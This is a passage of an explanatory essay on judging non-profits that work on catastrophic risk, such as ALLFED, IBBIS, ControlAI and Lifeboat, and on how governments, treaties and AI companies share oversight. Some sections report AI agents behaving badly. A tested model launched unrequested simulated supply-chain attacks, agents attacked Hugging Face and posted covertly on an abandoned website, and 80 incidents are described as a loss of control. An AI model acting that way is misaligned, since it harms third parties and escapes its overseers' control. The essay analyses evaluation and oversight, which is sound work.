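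If an organisation's mechanism can't work, it protects nobody, however good its accounts are, so it would be a mistake to score each row out of ten and add up the scores. Cost and openness are more a matter of degree, and a donor might accept some weakness there from a group doing important work.

It makes sense to start with the criteria that are quickest to check. A donor can find out in ten minutes whether a group publishes accounts or a list of its mistakes. Counterfactual impact takes much longer to assess, and sometimes it can't be determined from the available documents.

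The table doesn't include famous advisers, because having them proves as little about other organisations as it does about Lifeboat. The forecasting researcher Sempere (2021) noticed in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that many groups in this field have famous advisers.

### How evaluators work now

Funders usually start with a problem and look for organisations afterwards. The most common test is the one that Bliss's advocates used, which looks at a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. The three multiply:

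good per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage rise in spending) × (percentage rise in spending / extra dollar)

Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on one problem and $1 billion on another. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% on the first and by 0.1% on the second. If the two are equally important and tractable, the money does 100 times as much good on the neglected one.

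People may neglect a problem because nobody can do anything about it. When Lifeboat announced a programme against antimatter, the field was neglected, but that didn't make it a good place for a donation. Knowing that a field is neglected also doesn't help much in judging a particular group that works in it.

Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to give away part of what they make from selling their companies, recommends individual groups. Its researchers look for features that tend to multiply the effect of a donation, such as a chance to influence a much larger government budget. They have argued, for example, that philanthropists neglect measures to limit a nuclear war after the first weapon has gone off. This argument is a good reason to consider groups working on response and resilience, but someone still has to check what those groups achieve.

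Early funders knew very little about how to judge these organisations. In February 2014 Open Philanthropy admitted that it didn't have "a strong understanding" of how more money would reduce the risks, "or of the track record of existing organizations in this field". Its inquiry, which it called "rather cursory", consisted mainly of conversations with two people, each of whom worked for a group on its list.

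Seven years later Sempere tried to improve on this by reviewing more than ten organisations and estimating each one's impact in numbers, but he ended up mostly with lists of questions. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, he relied on the fact that Open Philanthropy had given it $55 million and then another $8 million. This is understandable, since a big funder may have private information. But if every small donor follows the same funder, it will look as if many donors have reached the same judgement separately.

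His verdict on the Cambridge centre shows another difficulty, which is that the result depends on the assessor's priorities. He skimmed its researchers' past work and counted about 5 as "aligned" with his priorities, 4 as uncertain and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". Someone who agrees with Cremer and Kemp that the field is too narrow could take the same count as a point in the centre's favour.

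Sempere was more useful on possible harm. A British parliamentary group for future generations spent only about $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020 and recruited 75 parliamentarians, though it said it hadn't yet changed government policy. Sempere liked the group, but pointed out that a poor first impression could put politicians off the subject. He also noted that a weak group might discourage somebody better from starting one, a risk few organisations would mention in an annual report.

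He also reported that one of his earlier reviews had significant errors in at least 3 of the 10 items it covered, and that another had 2 significant errors in 24. Readers can use those figures to decide how far to trust him.

### What happened to 23 grants

The second of those reviews was Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. The fund makes small grants, often to individuals, and he waited at least two years before checking what had come of them:

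| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30–40%, but in his table 11 of the 23 grants (48%), making up 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes had also gone well, the rate would be 74% of grants. He relied mainly on quick web searches, and when he followed up some of the unknown cases, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. So the largest source of uncertainty is that grantees didn't report what they had done.

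One grant paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before, which comes to a few cents a view. Sempere judged this better than expected. He also admitted that nobody knew how many viewers became researchers or donors, which is the outcome that matters.

He kept most individual verdicts private because a mistaken one could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk. That is fair to a single researcher, but an organisation that asks the public for money should expect less protection.

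Longtermist projects still have no equivalent of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities largely on cost-effectiveness. When Eevee (2023) asked why, in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a blogger called Larks replied that he had reviewed AI safety groups for many years, but it had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and he couldn't tell how many people it helped. Another participant thought the uncertainties were so large that numbers would mainly help grant-makers clarify their own intuitions.

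### Feeding people without sunlight

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a good case for testing that view, because its researchers have published their estimates in enough detail for others to change them. ALLFED works on resilience, aiming to prevent mass starvation if a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid blocks the sunlight that crops need.

Some of the best-known modelling of this danger is in *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022), which simulated six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, and worked out how crops and fish catches would respond. It estimated that a war between America and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. It also found that with more than 5 million tonnes of soot, almost every country would have mass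 food shortages. Livestock and fish couldn't make up for the lost crops, and cutting food waste would help only a little. These figures depend on the amount of soot, which modellers dispute.

The world stores roughly half a year's food, and the darkness could last five years or more. Storing enough for the whole period would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and buying it quickly would push up prices and starve poor people now. But most factories and power stations outside the bombed areas would still work, and ALLFED wants governments to prepare to use them to make foods that need little or no sunlight.

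These "resilient foods" include seaweed, mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Resilient food*, an introductory article, also lists moving cold-tolerant crops to more suitable climates, building greenhouses quickly, and no longer using crops for biofuel and most animal farming. Several of these already exist. For example, companies have used bacteria to turn natural gas into animal feed. Nobody has shown that they could be scaled up to feed billions of people within months, while frightened governments kept trading with each other.

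ALLFED's researchers also study smaller disasters that would cut the world's food by about 10%. A shortfall of that size would roughly triple the price of grain, and many people couldn't afford it, even though there would in principle be plenty to eat. Grain provides about half of all calories and livestock eat 35% of the grain, so switching animals to other feed could replace a food shortfall of about 18%.

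### The price of a life

In their model of these smaller disasters, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, estimated what it would cost to save a life by writing an international plan in advance. The calculation is essentially

cost per life = cost of plan / (yearly chance of shortfall × deaths × improvement in chance of success × years the plan lasts)

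"Success" means that the new foods keep anyone from starving. Suppose, using round numbers from the middle of their ranges, that the plan costs $5 million, lasts ten years, and raises the chance of success by three percentage points. Suppose also that the chance of a shortfall is 1% a year and that it would kill 400 million people. The plan would then save 0.01 × 400 million × 0.03 × 10, or 1.2 million lives, at about $4 each.

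The 1.2 million figure is the expected number of lives saved, an average over everything that might happen. The plan will most likely save nobody, because there is a 90% chance of no shortfall in ten years. Even if one came, the plan would have only a 3% chance of saving anyone. The average is high because there is a roughly 0.3% chance that the plan saves 400 million people.

Denkenberger and Pearce give a range of $0.30 to $300 per life for the plan. They compare this with about $3,000 for the best ways of saving lives in poor countries at the time. The next table keeps the other inputs fixed and varies two, the number of deaths and how much the plan helps:

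| Deaths without the new foods | Plan adds 10 percentage points | Plan adds 1 point | Plan adds 0.01 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | $0.25 | $2.50 | $250 |
| 400 million | $1.25 | $12.50 | $1,250 |
| 20 million | $25 | $250 | $25,000 |

The highest cost estimate is 100,000 times the lowest, although only two inputs differ between them. The plan is excellent value at the lowest estimate but much worse value than buying mosquito nets at the highest.

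The last column is more pessimistic than anything in the published results, because Denkenberger and Pearce assumed that a plan must add at least one percentage point. They say a smaller improvement wouldn't be reasonable. But ministers can panic and leave a plan unused, so this assumption needs evidence. Without the assumption, their upper limit of $300 would be considerably higher.

Even so, assuming 400 million deaths, a plan would save lives for less than $3,000 each if it raised the chance of success by more than about 0.004 percentage points, or one in 24,000. Someone who accepted the other inputs would have to think the plan almost useless to reject it, though doubts about those inputs could also be grounds for rejecting it. It is reasonable to conclude that somebody should write the plan, but not to tell donors that it saves lives for $4 each.

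Mass training fares much worse in the same model. Teaching people in advance how to produce the foods would cost $10–100 billion, and the cost per life ranges from $200 to $700,000. The researchers' method didn't make every option they considered look cheap, which counts in their favour.

### Comparing food with AI safety

ALLFED's researchers later made a bolder claim. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared their foods with research on AI safety. They ran the model twice, once partly with answers from a survey of researchers and once with Sandberg's own inputs:

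| Average estimate | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's long-term potential lost in a full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Potential lost in a 10% food shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the nuclear-war loss that the proposed preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Confidence that the next dollar does more good on food than on AI safety | 98% | 99% |

The two versions differ by a factor of more than 400 in the second row, yet both end with near certainty. This agreement offers limited reassurance because they have the same structure and use identical figures for AI, so an error in what they share would make both wrong.

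The survey is also weak. Only 8 of the 32 researchers replied, and four of them were affiliated with ALLFED. In 2018, with seven replies, the average estimated loss from a nuclear war was 17%. One extra reply would have had to be over 200% to raise that average to 42%, so something else about the answers or the averaging must have changed.

Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list the survey's biases and warn that, because the far future is so hard to predict, their overall confidence should be much lower than the model's output. They also say that three to five of the most important inputs would have to be pessimistic at once to reverse the result, but this applies only if one accepts their ranges.

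Sempere didn't accept them. When he put his own figures into the 2018 version, the confidence for the next dollar fell from about 95% to 50%. For the last dollar of a $100 million programme, it fell from about 60% to 15%, though he thought 15% was too low. He still considered the case for some organisation in this area fairly solid, but he had doubts about ALLFED itself because some of his colleagues didn't think its work was very good.

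Three outside experts reviewed the 2022 paper for the Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (Reinstein, 2023) quotes from their reviews. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, was struck by how important the paper could be, but thought it premature to move money away from AI safety because of it. He wanted proof that doing nothing would be worse, because soaring food prices would give companies a strong reason to produce these foods anyway. If companies would do so, ALLFED's counterfactual impact is the time it saves them. Even a few months could matter enormously, because there is only half a year's food in store. Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, pointed out that nobody had tested whether a model with a different structure would produce the same result.

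The AI side of the comparison is also out of date. Denkenberger and colleagues put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, but Coefficient Giving alone spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025. They allowed for $3 billion of total spending, so bigger budgets alone don't overturn the result. The timing of powerful AI may matter more, because they expect such AI either to destroy humanity or to provide better ways of surviving a famine, and food preparations would lose their value in both cases. Preparations meant to last 20 years would lose three quarters of their useful life if such AI arrived after five years.

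ALLFED's researchers seem to revise their figures. A reader commenting on the 2018 post *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* objected to an upper estimate of 7% a year for nuclear war. He had a point, since at that rate the chance of 75 years without one is about 0.4%. The upper estimates in the 2022 versions are 2% and 1.5%, and both take the years without a nuclear war into account.

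### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A donor who compares many organisations and picks the one with the highest estimated impact will usually find that it achieves less than estimated. The top-ranked organisation tends to be good, but its estimate also tends to contain errors in its favour. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

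Suppose ten charities are equally good, but each estimate of how good they are is typically too high or too low by a factor of three. Even if nobody exaggerates, the charity with the highest estimate will usually look about five times as good as it is. If the typical error is a factor of ten, it will look about thirty times as good.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what an ordinary charity achieves, and to move uncertain estimates further. Let *s* be the typical variation in charities' true cost-effectiveness and *e* the typical error in an estimate, both measured in powers of ten. If both follow a bell curve on that scale, the best guess keeps only a fraction

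*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

of the distance between the ordinary charity and the estimate. Say that an ordinary charity spends $10,000 to save a life, and that charities typically differ from this by a factor of ten (*s* = 1). Here are two invented charities:

| | Speculative charity | Well-tested charity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated cost per life | $1 | $500 |
| Typical error in the estimate | Factor of 100 | Factor of 2 |
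| Fraction of the distance kept (*w*) | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Cost per life after adjustment | About $1,600 | About $640 |

After the adjustment, the speculative charity that looked 500 times better comes out worse. It is still much better than an ordinary charity, so the adjustment isn't a reason to ignore speculative work. But it does mean that a small experiment that reduces the error can be more useful to such a group than another, more elaborate model.

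The formula corrects for luck but not for bias. The people who estimate a cause's value often already believe in it, as with ALLFED's survey, and they tend to err in the same direction.

Sempere's review of grants is a small check on whether one funder suffered from the curse. Of the 17 grants he could judge, six beat expectations and six fell short, so there is no clear sign of it, though the six others he couldn't judge might change that.

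### When one group can harm everyone

Even a group with a good estimate can do damage that the estimate leaves out. The Future of Life Institute's film about killer drones reached a million views. According to Seth Baum, whom Sempere quotes, many international security specialists disliked it, and this made it harder for the people behind the film to reach them.

A less obvious risk is that ALLFED's work could make nuclear war more likely, because leaders who thought their people could survive a nuclear winter might fear war less. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that this effect would cancel about 4% of the benefit of preparation in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's. These are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for preparation to do more harm than good. If preparation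 prevents 20% of the loss from a war, it does net harm only if it makes war more than 25% more likely, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

Some harms become more likely because many groups are working on the same problem. Imagine that ten laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus more dangerous, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. One mistaken laboratory is enough to make the method public, however careful the others are. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

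The best protection is to ask the others first. If the ten laboratories voted and published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall to about one in 7,000. But they would share some blind spots, so voting would help less than this figure suggests. Requiring everyone to agree would be too cautious. If publishing were a good idea and each laboratory had a 90% chance of seeing it, all ten would agree only 35% of the time.

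Campaigns for new laws are less exposed to this curse, because a bill needs a majority of legislators to pass. Criticism of the field should not be subject to a vote by colleagues, because a rule of deferring to them would have made it easier to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper.

Publishing dangerous information is the clearest example of a harm an organisation cannot undo. A recipe for a weapon is an obvious hazard, but drawing attention to the weapon can also be dangerous. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. An organisation that warns the public about engineered viruses should therefore ask whether the details help defenders more than attackers, and whether it could share them only with people who can fix the problem.

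The Microsoft researchers who got AI-designed proteins past DNA-screening software told the software's makers before publishing, and IBBIS now handles requests to see the most sensitive data. Withholding sensitive data can also hide bad work, so at least one independent expert should read whatever a group withholds. The risk of misuse doesn't justify hiding a budget, because a budget wouldn't help a terrorist.

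### Four organisations compared

The criteria give quite different pictures of Lifeboat, IBBIS, ControlAI and ALLFED. "Unknown" marks something that a donor should ask the organisation about:

| | Lifeboat | IBBIS | ControlAI | ALLFED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated threat | Many, from AI to antimatter | Dangerous DNA orders | Superintelligence beyond human control | Global loss of crops |
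| Mechanism | Sensible for BioShield, missing for AIShield | Sound, if suppliers also check customers | Plausible, but needs a law and then other countries | Plausible for each food, unproven at scale |
| Evidence | No working shield or refuge | Good at recognising sequences, but customer checks often fail | A bill in Parliament, no ban | Models and papers, no large trial |
| Counterfactual impact | Unknown, probably small | Unknown, since other screening tools exist | Clear for the bill's text, unknown for policy | Unknown, since companies might act anyway |
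| Cost | Just over $500,000 raised by late 2011, unknown since | Unknown | About three advisers for its British briefings, total unknown | Unknown |
| Possible harm | NanoShield could be misused | Details of missed sequences could help attackers | Broad offences could catch defensive work | Leaders might fear nuclear war less |
| Openness | Founder's aim differed from the mission statement | Open software, donors unknown | Published draft bill, donors unknown | Published models, budget query unanswered in 2021 |
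| Correcting errors | Softened its claims about grey goo, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Revised its estimates and answered reviewers |

IBBIS has the best evidence and Lifeboat the worst. ControlAI and ALLFED are harder to rank against each other, because the ranking depends mostly on how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is compared with a global famine, and on whether a British campaign can influence America and China. The table can't settle those questions, but it shows where more information would help.

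ALLFED could fill its gaps fairly easily. In 2021 Sempere asked for its staff numbers and 2020 budget and got no answer, and he couldn't look them up because it wasn't registered as a charity that has to file a public return. Publishing current accounts would fix this. ALLFED already has plenty of publications. It says that four of the ten most prolific authors on existential and global catastrophic risk are associated with it, citing a review that its own team contributed to. A large trial of one food, timed from the order to start until the first full shipment, would be better evidence than another ten papers. In September 2025 ALLFED helped run a workshop in Seattle on producing food without farmland, and the participants included companies that could take part in such a trial.

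For IBBIS, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the red-team study and comparing suppliers that use its tools and standards with similar suppliers that don't. ControlAI could ask an independent researcher to interview politicians it has briefed and others it hasn't. Lifeboat should start by providing its latest accounts and a list of programmes it is prepared to close.

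## How do they compare with governments, treaty bodies and companies?

IBBIS can't make a DNA supplier screen its orders, and ControlAI can't make Parliament pass its bill. Governments, treaty bodies and companies have powers that these groups lack, but they also have weaknesses of their own:

| | Governments | Treaty bodies | Companies | Non-state organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Can pass laws and punish | Only what member countries grant | Over their own products | None |
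| Access to secrets | Can demand them, if a law allows it | By agreement with each country | Complete for their own work | By permission, or from leaks |
| Expertise | Broad, but industry pays better | Deep in older fields such as nuclear power | Best on their own systems | Often deep, with few people |
| Speed | Usually slow, fast in an emergency | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Independence | Exposed to politics and lobbying | Exposed to powerful members | Low, since safety can cost them money | Depends on donors and on who grants access |
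| Staying power | Laws last, budgets may not | Decades | Can rewrite a policy at any time | Lasts as long as the funding |

### Governments that test and plan

Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable AI models. The institute has public money and can consult defence and intelligence agencies, which have information about weapons that they wouldn't share with a charity.

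In September 2026 it reported on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful released model. It had tested a pre-release version with the filters against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated and were outside the task, and nobody had asked for the attack.

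The break-in at Hugging Face couldn't show how often AI agents do such things, but this test measures the rate under controlled conditions and compares two models. The rate might differ outside a simulation, and the filters would presumably reduce it.

The institute published its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI started releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but the institute has no power under British law to block a model or demand one for testing, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers still weren't letting it test models before release, although they had backed the idea at the Bletchley Park summit. The institute is also part of a government department whose job includes helping the technology industry grow.

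A US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, covers catastrophic risks in general. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these risks every ten years. Officials must then plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe and test the plan in an exercise.

The department assigned the first assessment to RAND, one of the think tanks that Open Philanthropy had funded. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* came out in October 2024, ten months after the law's deadline. It covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, and concludes that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade.

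A report every ten years is frequent enough for supervolcanoes but far too infrequent for AI. The first came out before AI agents had attacked a real company, and the next isn't due until about 2033. Still, the law requires future officials to examine these risks even if they find them boring or embarrassing, and no charity can compel them to. The assessment is only a document, so the law's practical value depends on the plan and the exercise.

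### Two treaties, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, and nearly 190 countries belong to it. It has no inspectors. A support unit of about four people in Geneva organises meetings and collects countries' declarations. The convention costs its members roughly $2 million a year, less than a twentieth of what the Future of Life Institute spends.

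The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. This takes up only about a third of the budget, since the agency also works on subjects such as reactor safety and cancer treatment.

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention provided no inspectors, and a formal complaint would have gone to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992. Governments later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system,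 but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

The IAEA did better in North Korea, at first. In 1992 its analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a closer inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had spotted the problem 14 years earlier but couldn't make North Korea stop. It had also missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, because it mostly inspected sites that Iraq had declared. It now has wider powers, but only in countries that have agreed to them.

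Germs are much harder to track than plutonium, so more money wouldn't turn the biological convention into another IAEA. Plutonium comes from reactors, and the agency counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A milligram of bacteria that doubles every half hour would, with enough nutrients, become a kilogram after 20 doublings, or ten hours. A country could therefore keep almost nothing in stock until it wanted a weapon, and its equipment might look just like a vaccine factory's. A larger staff could still investigate suspicious outbreaks and compare countries' declarations with other evidence.

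AI falls somewhere between the two. MIRI's proposed treaty relies on inspectors' ability to count large groups of chips, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers which international bodies might suit AI. One would resemble the United Nations' climate panel and try to establish what scientists agree on. Another, modelled partly on the IAEA, would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. According to the paper, standards alone do nothing about rivalry between states, and addressing it requires monitoring or controlling inputs such as chips.

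They also doubt that such a body could update its standards quickly enough, and they don't know what would persuade countries to join. The Biological Weapons Convention illustrates the trade-off, since a treaty that requires little of its members can attract nearly every country and still fail to stop a determined cheat.

### What companies promise

Companies can act much faster than treaty bodies, but they can also reverse their commitments faster. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped this promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy also introduced regular risk reports.

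The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may get ahead. But at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted the same rule, none would have to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why companies spend too little on protecting others. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million and prevents £200 million of expected harm, of which only £10 million would fall on the company. The company would lose £40 million by paying for the safeguard, even though society would gain £150 million overall. A law can change this calculation, for example by making the company liable for the rest of the harm.

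On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk some embarrassment but not a fine. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

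Chemical companies started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that American members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. The programme then had no real penalties for members that did badly, so a company could benefit from its reputation without improving.

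The AI accord has already had more effect than that comparison might suggest. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced work with outside evaluators and linked it to the accord. But the accord was only partly responsible, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to such evaluators on 12 September, before the accord existed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same.

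### How much outsiders get to see

METR's work with the two companies depends on their permission. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit examine some of its records. The researchers initially had two days on site, and two more visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

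To read all 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, the three would have had to get through about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers.

The limits may also have kept METR from seeing some of what the agents did. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman, citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had set the terms and supplied data for only one week. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had apparently been using it for weeks. METR's findings about the attack may be accurate, but they aren't necessarily a full account of what the agents did that summer.

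According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a proper investigation should allow investigators to interview staff, read complete transcripts, run the models involved to see whether they do the same thing again, and search the training data for similar incidents. The records of one attack can show what happened, but finding out why takes experiments, and searching the training data would help to show whether the attack was unusual.

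Anthropic started giving METR much wider access in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest. SecureBio, which monitors sewage for outbreaks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems work secretly against their developers.

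| | METR and a colleague at OpenAI, after July | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Time | Six days on site | No end date announced | Four months |
| Access | Reportedly one week of data | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records |
| What the company can withhold | OpenAI reportedly set the terms | Customer data, legally protected material and the models' design | Anything it considers infeasible, insecure or commercially sensitive to share |
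| Right to speak | Published a report | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can object in public | Can explain the limits of its access in public |

Apollo's right to describe the limits on its evaluation is valuable because, without it, readers couldn't tell whether Apollo had found no problem or hadn't been able to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, and OpenAI admits that METR's new assessments at the company are narrower than METR had proposed.

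NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. Both points are fair, and Apollo will have far longer inside the company than the July investigators did.

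Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. That addresses one conflict of interest, but both companies still choose who examines them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, as does a congressional fellow whose next job depends on a few donors.

A government can investigate further without a company's invitation. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face incident was just one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can contest that accusation, but the state can use the lawsuit to demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which METR has no power to do.

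### The governance triangle

Many of these arrangements involve more than one kind of body. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2009), in *The Governance Triangle*, devised a way to map them. They drew a triangle with states, firms and non-governmental organisations at its corners, and placed each scheme according to how large a part each of them plays in running it. This gives seven zones, which the following examples illustrate:

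| Who takes part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| State | California's law on AI safety plans |
| Firm | Anthropic's February 2026 policy |
| Non-state organisation | The AI Safety Index |
| State and firm | The White House accord |
| State and non-state organisation | RAND's assessment for Homeland Security |
| Firm and non-state organisation | METR's work inside Anthropic |
| All three | American DNA screening, in which NIST sets tests, suppliers check orders and groups such as IBBIS supply tools |

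Abbott and Snidal argue that a good scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. No single kind of body has all four. They also divide regulation into five stages: setting the agenda, negotiating a rule, implementing it, monitoring compliance and enforcing the rule.

A weakness at one stage can undo success at the others. If each of the five stages has an 80% chance of working and the stages are independent, the chance that all five work is only 33%. Making agenda-setting certain to work would raise this to only 41%. If nobody can enforce a rule against a company that refuses to comply, success at the other four stages won't stop that company.

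It makes sense to identify which stage a scheme lacks before adding another organisation to it. The AI Safety Index has plenty of expertise but no enforcement, which another panel of professors wouldn't provide. The accord has a president's backing and the companies' signatures, but needs independent monitoring and some consequence for breaking it.

The triangle is less helpful for showing who has more power. METR's work at OpenAI and at Anthropic would both go on the side between firms and non-state organisations, although METR has far more freedom at Anthropic. A scheme in the middle of the triangle could also let everyone avoid blame. If a dangerous DNA order got through, the supplier could blame the software, the software's makers could blame NIST's test, and NIST could say it never saw the order. Written rules about who must act would help prevent this.

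### Why asteroid defence was easier to hand over

Defence against asteroids started largely with enthusiasts and later became a job for public agencies. In 1996 astronomers set up the Spaceguard Foundation in Italy to coordinate the search for asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. Many of the observers were volunteers. Congress had already asked NASA to study the problem by then, and a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 had drawn worldwide attention. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, which it reached slightly late, around 2010.

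Another private group, the B612 Foundation, planned a space telescope to find smaller asteroids but couldn't raise the roughly $450 million needed. NASA is now building its own, called NEO Surveyor. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately crashed into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Advocates had shown that this work was worth doing, but it needed government funding.

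This hand-over was easier than most because astronomers can measure the hazard, whereas nobody can settle an argument about extinction from AI with similar measurements. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its path decades ahead. If they find 90% of the large asteroids and none is on course to hit the Earth, the risk from that group falls by about 90%. In February 2025, NASA briefly put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Further observations reduced that to almost zero within about a week.

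It also helped that nobody makes money from asteroids hitting the Earth. No company lobbied against the telescopes, and no country feared falling behind a rival. AI companies, by contrast, expect to earn enormous sums from the systems that worry people. DNA screening falls in between. Software can recognise a known virus, and DNA suppliers don't profit from attacks, but they save money by skipping the checks.

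In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By then NASA had found fewer than half, because Congress hadn't paid for the telescopes it needed. A government can take over a task and still not finish it, so outside groups are still useful for counting what remains to be done and complaining about delays.

### Which tasks suit which body

Non-state organisations are best at noticing neglected dangers, working out remedies and criticising the people in charge. They can start work before there is public pressure to act, as the asteroid hunters did, and they can abandon a bad idea without worrying about voters. They are poorly suited to running anything that requires legal force or billions of pounds.

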